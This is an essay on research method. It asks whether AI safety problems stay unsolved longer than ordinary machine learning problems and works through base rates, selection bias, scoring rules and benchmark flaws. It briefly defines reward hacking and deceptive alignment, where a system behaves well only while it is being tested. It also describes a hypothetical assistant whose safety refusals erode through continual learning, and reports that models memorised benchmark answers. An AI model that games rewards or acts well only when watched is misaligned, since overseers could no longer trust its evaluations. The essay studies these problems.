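# Unsolved machine learning problems outside AI safety as a comparison class for safety problems

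## The question and what a comparison could settle

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from acting in harmful or dangerous ways. Much of their work concerns failures of machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Several of these failures have stayed unsolved for years, and some researchers take this as evidence that making AI safe is unusually hard. But machine learning has other long-standing failures that researchers mostly discuss without mentioning safety. For example, a model that learns a new task tends to lose some of its skill at earlier ones. If failures of that sort last just as long, the age of the safety failures is weak evidence that safety is unusually hard.

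A safety-labelled problem is a machine learning failure that a dated AI safety agenda or paper names as a safety problem. An unclaimed problem is one that no safety agenda had named by the date the lists close. A problem persists if it remains unsolved after a stated time, by a criterion the researcher chose beforehand.

### Models, benchmarks and the problems on each side

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A modern language model has billions of them. To train a model, developers run examples through it, score how far each output is from the one they wanted, and use an algorithm to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by acting, and the score is a reward for good outcomes. In either case,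 no programmer writes the resulting behaviour by hand. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a trained system's control structures sit in "inscrutable weights", so ordinary software safety methods are not enough. When a model forgets a skill or takes a dangerous action, there is no faulty line of code to correct, which is one reason to expect both kinds of failure to last.

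Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Scores have risen largely because of scale, meaning the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into training. Scale complicates the history of any problem because some failures shrink as models grow, even if nobody works on them specifically, and others may first appear in large models. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of blog posts, observes that growth in scale has historically brought qualitative changes in how these systems behave.

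Four unclaimed problems serve as the main cases. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. Sample efficiency concerns how many examples a model needs to learn a skill, which is often far more than a person needs. Compositional generalization is the ability to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, as when a child learns a new verb and immediately uses it in sentences she has never heard. Reliability over long inputs is the ability to use a long document as accurately as a short one. People who write about these problems usually treat them as limits on what AI can do. For instance, *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists continuous learning and memory among the bottlenecks that could delay AI that can do most knowledge work.

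The safety-labelled side has had agendas to define it. One early example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016 and illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, later sorted the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the last of which covers the wider setting in which people use a system. The failures that recur most often in this literature are these:

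- Reward hacking: a system earns a high reward by a route its designers did not intend.
- Goal misgeneralization: a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there.
- Adversarial vulnerability: a model gives wrong or forbidden outputs when somebody crafts an input for that purpose.
- Deceptive alignment: a system recognises that it is under test and behaves well only for the test.
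- Scalable oversight: people have to judge the work of a system when they cannot check that work themselves.

### From persistence to difficulty

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, states the inference plainly. It describes two technical obstacles. Engineers find it difficult to specify an objective that matches what they meant, and a system may fail to take on even a correctly specified objective. Attempts to deal with this have not produced convincing solutions "despite rather extensive investigations", which the paper says "suggests that the problem is fundamentally hard, on a technical level."

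The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Its statement *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would bring an unprecedented catastrophe. MIRI wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act as people intend. How long such a halt would last depends on how hard that problem is.

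What the inference lacks is a base rate: the share of ordinary machine learning problems that would also have stayed open for as long. Bayes' rule shows where the missing number belongs. Let H be the hypothesis that a safety problem is unusually hard. The odds on H after ten years without a solution are

odds before × P(unsolved after ten years, if H) ÷ P(unsolved after ten years, if ordinary).

The last term is the base rate, which affects how much the same observation about safety should change a reader's view of H. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unusually hard problem has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years and that the reader initially gives H a 50 percent chance. If 20 percent of ordinary problems last that long, the ratio is 4.5 and the reader should move to about 82 percent. If 70 percent do, the ratio is about 1.3 and the reader should move only to about 56 percent.

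Several old safety problems count as separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment, for example, are both harder to catch because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so a single missing method could be holding up work on both.

The criterion for "solved" can also make the ratio uninformative. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. One premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That may be a sound reason for pessimism about guarantees, but that standard is useless as a test of persistence. Every problem in computing fails it, so the base rate is 100 percent and failing it doesn't distinguish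 safety research from anything else.

The four unclaimed problems also do not supply the base rate by themselves. They are well known partly because they lasted, and a base rate must also count problems that were solved and forgotten. Even if the four were a random sample and all remained open, they would be statistically compatible with a true persistence rate as low as 47 percent (the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval). They show that problems can stay open for a long time without a safety label, but not how often this happens.

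As of October 2026, no study appears to have collected the rates for both groups and compared them. The closest is an opinion survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results, from October 2023, for 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. Some of them were asked how hard the alignment problem is "compared to other problems in AI". Of those who answered, 36 percent called it harder and another 21 percent much harder. On the whole, they did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

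This is weak evidence on persistence. Respondents first read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which may have primed them, and each had to decide for themselves which other problems to compare alignment with. Some may have called alignment hard because it was still unsolved, in which case the survey repeats that inference instead of testing it. In the next round, conducted in December 2024 and described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 72 percent of the 1,580 respondents wanted more safety research, but people can want more research on a problem without judging it to be difficult. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* finds no consensus on the difficulty and lays out a ten-step scale of positions, from alignment by default to alignment that is impossible in principle.

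### Three explanations for a gap

If the comparison showed that safety-labelled problems persist more often, this could be because they are harder in themselves, because people selectively apply the label to problems that have already proved hard to solve, or because the problems' definitions include an opponent or a target that changes, which keeps them open. Each explanation implies a different pattern in the persistence gap as the comparison becomes stricter.

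| Explanation | Lists fixed in advance | Problems with and without an opponent or moving target compared separately | Like matched with like on age, effort and type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Selection | Gap vanishes | No gap left to explain | No gap left to explain |
| Definition | Gap remains | Gap vanishes | Gap vanishes if the matching includes these features |

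Many people argue that alignment is hard. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that human values are too vague to state quantitatively and that an agent's own values could change as it learns from a complex environment. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* claims that every approach faces the same obstacle. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but still considers the problem hard. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he worries about overseeing systems smarter than people, and his colleague Jan Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode". A comparison of past problems cannot test whether Hubinger's worry is justified, because such systems do not exist yet. The same article reports that Dalrymple now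 thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, so at least one of the people who made the original inference has since seen evidence against it.

Some arguments that safety problems are hard would apply equally to machine learning problems outside safety. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects mathematical results on how hard it is to verify what a program will do. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method handles every case in a practical amount of time. For sufficiently expressive programs, no method can handle every case at all. These results concern worst cases, and they apply whether the property to be verified is that a model never deceives its user or that it understands every new combination of words it knows. They give no reason to expect the first problem to stay open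 longer than the second.

A problem can also stay unsolved because it is neglected rather than hard. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) says that researchers' incentives already favour best-case performance, and that work on its other hard problems, including safety, has less money and fewer people. A gap between safety problems and the comparison problems is therefore evidence of a difference in difficulty only if both groups received comparable effort.

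Selection alone can make safety problems look more persistent than other problems. Suppose researchers notice 100 failures in the same year, and 30 are still open a decade later, with no difference in persistence between kinds of failure. If a group then writes a safety agenda by choosing ten of the 30 open problems, every problem on its list has persisted, compared with 20 of the other 90, or 22 percent. Had the group chosen ten at random at the start, about three would have persisted. This selection effect must influence real agendas to some degree. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, was unlikely to include a problem that somebody had solved before 2021.

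Fixing the lists in advance keeps hindsight from influencing which problems are included, but it doesn't remove every selection effect. If researchers deliberately filled the early safety agendas with problems they expected to survive growth in scale, and chose well, those problems would persist more often even in a fair comparison. This would mean that those particular problems are hard, but not that the next safety problem will be.

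Hardly anyone seems to have argued the selection explanation in full. Großmann comes closest, warning that if nobody states beforehand what a system is supposed to do, almost any bad result can later be called unintended and therefore "misalignment". His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did what people wanted by the standards of the time, but if Transformers later caused severe harm, a critic judging by outcomes would have to say it had been misaligned all along. Großmann is discussing how to label incidents rather than research problems, but his remedy of specifying the target in advance applies to both.

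Two other sources suggest that little separates the groups. A policy report by the New Lines Institute (2026) describes the reliability problems of lower-stakes machine learning as coming together in safety-critical uses. On that account, the same failure could be called a safety problem or an ordinary one depending on the stakes. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper by Anthropic researchers which claims that the most advanced systems will fail unpredictably rather than by coherently pursuing the wrong goals. Kinne thinks the claim needs closer scrutiny. If it holds up, much of what people fear as a safety problem would look like ordinary unreliability in a system that can do more damage.

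The definition explanation starts from how the problems are worded. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the 2021 agenda defines the robustness problem as how to make systems reliable "in the face of adversaries and highly unusual situations", and adversaries respond to every fix. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* describes "continually evolving" safety challenges. Großmann argues that the target of alignment shifts as human values change, partly because of AI itself. At the upper end of the scale in *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, methods that worked on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, so each advance in ability reopens the problem.

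Such definitions can by themselves create a gap in persistence rates. Suppose problems with an opponent or a moving target persist 80 percent of the time and all others 30 percent, whatever their label. If eight in ten safety-labelled problems have one of these features but only two in ten unclaimed problems do, the overall rates are 70 percent and 40 percent. The 30-point difference disappears when safety-labelled and unclaimed problems are compared separately among those with these features and those without.

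A definition that includes an opponent may be the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release and that users found ways around its precautions within a day. If the gap vanished when problems with and without an opponent were compared separately, people who deploy such systems would still have to deal with attackers. But they would know that the attackers account for the persistence, and that an unclaimed problem would probably last just as long if somebody were working against every solution to it.

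## Drawing up the two lists of problems

A researcher can tell difficulty, selection and definition apart only if she fixes both lists before looking at what became of the problems. This is hard to do for past problems, because anyone drawing up a list in 2026 already has a fair idea of which failures persist. The best alternative is to rely on problems chosen by people who could not have known the outcomes. The researcher takes a published document with a date and copies out every machine learning failure it describes as a problem, without adding any that seem to be missing or dropping any that now seem outdated. She starts timing each problem from the document's date, even if the problem is older. Before looking up any results, she also needs written rules for doubtful cases, such as two documents that describe one failure in different words.

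### Three safety agendas

Agendas from 2016, 2021 and 2024 can supply the safety-labelled side. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deal with accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. They name five problems and illustrate each with their office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
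- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has hours to inspect every cleaned office, so the robot has to learn from occasional thorough judgements and cheap signs such as visible dirt.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

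For *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues chose five problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. They set aside privacy, security, fairness and economic effects. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they surveyed 170 papers and proposed a subset of the problems they found. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking.

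Hendrycks and colleagues cover more ground in their 2021 agenda. Robustness includes deliberate attacks and rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. Monitoring includes detecting unusual inputs, honest output, calibration (whether a model that reports 70 percent confidence is right 70 percent of the time) and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Alignment concerns human values that are hard to specify, and the fourth area concerns dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. One version of the agenda calls this fourth area external safety and another calls it systemic safety, so a researcher has to record which version she used.

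"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" selects problems that are likely to last. It focuses on cases where greater capability is expected to reduce safety, or where the problem is otherwise "poised to become more challenging in this decade".

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Seven of the challenges concern the scientific understanding of language models, six their development and deployment, and five their place in society. The list includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse, and the lack of faithful tools for explaining what a model does. It also includes economic disruption and weak governance, which are not machine learning failures and don't belong on a list of them. Other entries would fit on an ordinary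 list of engineering problems, such as the effect of a prompt's wording on a model's score and the leaking of test questions into its training data. Anwar and colleagues also recommend the agenda to readers who "are not primarily motivated by safety".

Researchers have had ten years to work on the 2016 list, about five on the 2021 list and about two on the 2024 list. Only the 2016 list can therefore be used to estimate persistence over ten years, and it has five entries. Even if all five are still open, the true persistence rate could be as low as 55 percent, by the same calculation that gives 47 percent for the four unclaimed problems.

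How broadly each problem is defined also affects the comparison. Amodei and colleagues treat distributional shift as one problem, whereas Anwar and colleagues give jailbreaks and related attacks at least seven subheadings. If four of the ten problems on a list persist, the rate is 40 percent. Splitting one of those four into four separate entries would raise the rate to seven out of 13, or 54 percent, without any change in the facts. The researcher therefore has to use the same level of detail in both lists.

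### What belongs to AI safety

The agendas differ partly because people disagree about what the field covers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that the 2021 agenda takes a wider view of safety than the 2016 one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They think many researchers would agree that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In practice, they argue, people in the field often use a narrower definition. Some concentrate on catastrophic risks from future systems, and some treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. This leaves work on bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin, although it plainly aims to reduce harm.

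Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition because a field's boundaries influence its priorities and determine whose concerns come up when institutions discuss AI. It may well be the best definition for that purpose, but it cannot sort problems into two lists because it classifies projects by their aims. By this definition, an engineer who reduces forgetting so that a medical system can still recognise a rare disease is doing safety research, but one who uses the same method to improve a translation program is not. Nearly any failure can harm somebody, so nearly any machine learning problem could qualify as a safety problem, and the comparison list would be almost empty.

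*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines AI safety much more narrowly. It complains that the decision whether an area is relevant to safety "is often sociological rather than scientific". Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the label by default, companies present gains in ability as gains in safety, and grant applicants have a reason to describe ordinary research in safety terms. Ren and colleagues would limit AI safety to research goals that experiments can separate from general improvements in ability. This definition is unusable for a study of persistence, because it would remove any problem that larger models solved without special effort from the safety list and leave only those that scaling had not solved.

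With a dated list, the researcher doesn't have to settle which problems really count as safety problems. Calibration can be included because Hendrycks and colleagues called it a safety problem in 2021, whether or not they were right. But the choice of agenda still affects which problems get in, so the researcher should run the comparison twice, once with the narrow accident list of 2016 and once with all the machine learning failures in the broader agendas. A gap that appears with only one of these lists might be due more to where that list's boundary was drawn than to anything about safety.

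### When the label comes late

Selection can be less blatant than choosing an agenda entirely from problems that are still open. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers notice 100 problems and that 30 persist. Over the years, safety researchers take up half of the 30, because these still cause trouble, but only a tenth of the 70 that faded.

| | Persisted | Faded | Total | Share that persisted |
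|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as safety | 15 | 7 | 22 | 68% |
| Not labelled | 15 | 63 | 78 | 19% |
| All problems | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |

The labelled problems appear to persist three and a half times as often as the rest, but the label doesn't indicate greater difficulty, because it was assigned after the outcome and depended on it.

Medical statisticians call a close relative of this error immortal time bias. A patient who first receives a drug one year into a study must have survived that year, so counting it as time on the drug makes the drug look protective. Similarly, a failure that researchers noticed in 2006 and that was still open when a safety agenda first named it in 2016 had been open for ten years before it was labelled, so those years cannot count towards the persistence of safety-labelled problems. Safe exploration and distributional shift, which have older literatures,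 need this correction. Measuring persistence from the label date makes the correction, as long as the unclaimed problems in the other list were also open at that date.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues recommend selecting problems more deliberately. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general ability. They also appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake those that don't. They conclude that safety researchers should pay less attention to failures that scale will probably fix and turn to "other problems that will persist when scaling the current mainstream class of models". This is sensible advice on where to spend effort, but the more people follow it, the more the safety label comes to mean that somebody expected the problem to last. The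 2021 agenda's rule for choosing problems is an earlier form of the same idea, and its first author, Dan Hendrycks, is also an author of *Safetywashing*.

A good forecast could bias even a list fixed in advance. Suppose researchers writing an agenda can predict with 70 percent accuracy, on the day the same 100 problems are noticed, whether each one will last. They list 21 of the 30 that will persist and, by mistake, 21 of the 70 that will fade. Half of the problems on their list then persist, compared with 16 percent of the other 58.

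Probably nobody can forecast that well. Ren and colleagues consider it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks will be independent of general ability, and they regard verbal arguments as a poor guide. If they are right, foresight probably influenced the 2021 list less than intended. The bias should be stronger in agendas written after 2024, because researchers can now look up measured correlations. The 2016 agenda is the least exposed to this bias of the three, though Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems grew more complex.

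### A comparison list that keeps what faded

The four main unclaimed problems are famous partly because they have lasted, so the comparison list has to come from people who wrote about the weaknesses of machine learning years ago, when they could not tell which ones would last.

One such source, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, discusses five abilities that people have and that the machines of the time mostly lacked: intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, an understanding of causes, compositionality, and learning to learn (using earlier learning to pick up new tasks faster). In the Atari game Frostbite, for example, a new level may contain different numbers and combinations of objects. A player can cope with the new arrangement by understanding the game as a set of familiar objects, but not by memorising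 whole screens.

The paper appeared in April 2016, two months before the first safety agenda, so the two are a natural pair for a ten-year comparison. But five problems on each list are very few. If all five safety problems persisted and only two of the other five did, a split that lopsided would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) gives a longer list. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought that progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might soon stall. He described ten problems with deep learning, several of which also appear in some form on the safety agendas.

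| Problem in Marcus's list | Nearest heading on a safety agenda |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | In part, scalable oversight (2016) |
| Transfers little to changed situations | In part, distributional shift (2016) |
| Handles hierarchical structure poorly | None |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | In part, reasoning capabilities (2024) |
| Lacks transparency | Interpretability tools (2024) |
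| Makes little use of prior knowledge | None |
| Does not separate causation from correlation | None |
| Presumes a stable world | Distributional shift (2016) |
| Is easily fooled | Adversarial robustness (2021) |
| Is difficult to engineer with | None |

Only four of Marcus's ten problems have no counterpart in the safety agendas, and where some of the others go depends on when the lists close. When Marcus published in January 2018, none of these agendas had a heading for transparency or for how easily networks are fooled. Amodei and colleagues mention inputs that fool a network only as one way reward hacking could arise. By 2024 both problems had become headings. Marcus dates the discovery that deep networks are easy to fool to about 2013 and reports that nobody had found a robust solution four years later. Closing the lists in 2024 would therefore move an old, stubborn problem from the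 comparison group to the safety group, which would raise the comparison group's share of solved problems and lower the safety group's.

The most useful entries on Marcus's list are the ones that have aged badly. He thought that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son or whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chat assistants now routinely answer such questions. He also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and made up the word "schmister", for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, to show how easily people do it. Current language models can use such a word after reading one sentence about it. Whether this amounts to solving the underlying problem depends on the criterion, but these entries have to stay on the list. A researcher who dropped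 them because nobody worries about them any more would repeat the mistake that makes the famous four useless as a sample.

The ten problems may amount to fewer than ten separate cases. Marcus regards data hunger, easy fooling and the trouble with inference and transfer as extensions of one problem, which is that networks generalize badly beyond the range of their training examples. In 1997 he trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned those examples and handled some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd one, for example by returning 14 for 15. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so training never required the networks to output a 1 as the last digit. If Marcus is right about the common cause, one advance could solve several of the ten problems.

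A second list helps only if its authors worked independently. *AI Reasoning Systems* (July 2018) reports that six weaknesses of deep learning recur in the literature. The first four are the need for data, poor transfer, trouble with hierarchical data and weak open-ended inference. These match Marcus's first four in order, and both papers cite the same remark by Geoffrey Hinton about "exponential inefficiencies". The later paper probably drew on Marcus, directly or through others, so its agreement with him adds little.

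Marcus also chose problems that he expected to last. He argued that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence, so he did not expect more deep learning alone to fix the weaknesses he listed. His list is therefore a better comparison for the 2021 agenda than a neutral inventory would be.

### Were the four main cases unclaimed?

Catastrophic forgetting and reliability over long inputs are not among Marcus's ten problems or the five abilities that Lake and colleagues discuss. Unless another dated source names them, they can serve as case studies but cannot count toward the base rate. Sample efficiency and compositional generalization can count toward it if safety researchers had not already claimed them as safety problems.

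Compositional generalization appears to belong on the non-safety list, since none of the three safety agendas has a heading for it. Sample efficiency is less clear. Amodei and colleagues frame scalable oversight as a technical problem in which an agent sees its reward only a small fraction of the time, and they suggest testing whether it can learn Atari games from a few direct reports of the score. The agent must therefore learn from few human judgements, but it could do so and still need a vast amount of practice without rewards, so the wider problem of sample efficiency still fell outside the safety agendas.

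Safety researchers have used long inputs in experiments, but none of the agendas has a heading for them as a safety problem. Ren and colleagues report that researchers have studied scalable oversight with QuALITY, a set of questions that require a full understanding of long passages. The passages presumably stand in for work that a supervisor has no time to check.

Forgetting is the hardest of the four to place. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, in which a model keeps updating after release, and safety researchers have treated continual learning as both a goal and a risk. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models that adapt to a changing world and improve from new experience. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues listed the possibility that agents built on language models may be lifelong learners among the new risks that such agents pose.

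The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) explains the danger in detail. At present developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, so people use the same model that the evaluators tested. If the weights kept changing during use, the evaluators' report would soon describe a model that no longer existed. One example in the post is a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Forgetting is another danger, because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and new learning could overwrite it. According to the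 post, continual learning at scale has not yet reached the most advanced models and may still be some way off.

Most of this argument concerns what would happen if engineers succeeded at continual learning. Any hazard created by that success is a separate problem from forgetting, so it gives no reason to move forgetting to the safety list. But a model that loses its safety training has undergone catastrophic forgetting of a safety-relevant skill. On the strict definition of a safety-labelled problem, forgetting has therefore carried the label since January 2026 at the latest, though not on lists that close in 2016, 2018 or 2021. Someone drawing up the lists today could put forgetting on the safety side and date it from its discovery, which would count all the years before any safety agenda named it as years of an unsolved safety problem.

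## Deciding when a problem counts as solved

Even with both lists fixed, the persistence rate depends on what the researcher accepts as a solution. For instance, people could disagree about whether models that can use Marcus's made-up word "schmister" have solved the problem of learning from definitions. Before scoring any problems, the researcher needs to write a scoring rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

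### Four outcomes and their pass marks

Each problem needs a frozen test, one whose tasks and pass mark stay the same as systems improve. A workable pass mark is 95 percent of the usable tasks, meaning those for which a correct answer is scored as correct. Some published tests include tasks that are not usable. The rule also uses the gap between the pass mark and the best score when the test first appeared.

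| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Solved | A current system reaches the pass mark on the frozen test, and also on tasks of the same kind that its developer could not have seen |
| Much reduced | The system falls short of "solved" but has closed at least half of the gap |
| Worked around | The system has closed less than half of the gap alone, but reaches the pass mark with outside help that the test did not originally allow |
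| Still open | None of these conditions holds |

If the best score at the start was 15 percent and the pass mark is 95, a system has to reach 55 percent, halfway between them, for the problem to count as much reduced. The 95 percent pass mark and the halfway threshold are conventions, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with other values and report whether the result changes.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), includes an example of outside help. In the TravelPlanner test, an agent has to plan a trip of several days that meets many constraints. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6 percent of the time. Stronger models reached about 10 percent by 2024, and adding separate programs that checked and criticised each plan raised the best result to about 65 percent.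 By the rule above, the problem was still open. If the checkers had raised the score to 95 percent, the problem would have counted as worked around, because the model's own planning would not have improved.

In the main comparison, a problem should count as ended only if it is "solved". A second run can also count "much reduced" and "worked around" as endings, which is closer to what an engineer shipping a product cares about.

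Both lists must have the same pass mark. If safety problems had to reach 99.9 percent and the others only 95, the safety problems could stay unsolved longer for that reason alone. A model that answers 95 percent of questions about a long report is quite useful, but one that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests still grants one in 20. The stricter standard may therefore be right for deciding whether to release a system, and the researcher can apply it to both lists in a separate run.

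### What a saturated benchmark shows

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the best models are indistinguishable but well short of that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. People often take saturation as a sign that models have solved the underlying problem, but this definition does not require that.

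To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n tasks:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The square root in the first line estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce. When the observed difference is small by comparison, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, which gives an R of about 0.30 and an index of about 0.92.

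The sample is 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from reports that major developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known defects. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis of all the features. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old had saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks and those written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Using multiple-choice rather than open answers made no reliable difference, and neither did keeping the questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to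 show that secrecy doesn't help.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual calculation of chance variation divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. Dividing by n would lower the index for Math-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, moving it from their highest category to their second lowest. They report that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two versions (rank correlation 0.92), but that only 18 percent stay in the same category. The formula also partly produces the finding about size, because a larger n makes the index smaller for the same scores.

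A bigger drawback for a study of persistence is that the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. On LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, the best models cluster at about 79 percent. The index there is 0.99, higher than for Math-500, even though the models still fail about one task in five. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but the index doesn't distinguish stagnation from a solved benchmark. A high index shows that a benchmark no longer separates the best models, and the researcher still has to compare their scores with the pass mark.

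### Leaks and errors in SWE-bench Verified

Even a score above the pass mark can mislead. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults in real, publicly available software. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It withdrew its support in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

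The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). Many of the checks required details that the problem description never mentioned. For one problem, a repair could pass only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't give.

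If no model can fairly solve those 82 problems, 418 usable ones remain, and the highest fair score is 83.6 percent. A score of 80.9 percent is then equivalent to solving about 97 percent of the usable problems, which is above the pass mark. The slowdown could have been mostly due to how few fairly solvable problems were left.

However, OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some of the 80.9 percent therefore reflects memory, and nobody knows how much, so the score cannot show that models have solved software repair.

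In practice, the test was not entirely fixed either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic ran one of its models on 489, and Epoch uses 484. A model that solves 75 percent of 477 tasks would score about 71.5 percent on the full set if it failed the other 23, a difference of more than half the six-month gain.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that endorsement too, after finding faults in roughly 30 percent of its tasks (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). A researcher who switched to each new test in turn would have three series of scores that don't form a continuous record of progress on one problem.

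### FrontierMath and the harder test that followed

In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

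The two scores come from different versions of the test. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch raised several models' scores in January 2026 because its grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem. A larger review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, even a perfect model would have scored no higher than 62 percent on the old set, and research mathematics might have looked like a persistent problem.

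The corrections explain only part of the rise. If the best model at launch had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems, it would still have scored only about 34 percent on the new set.

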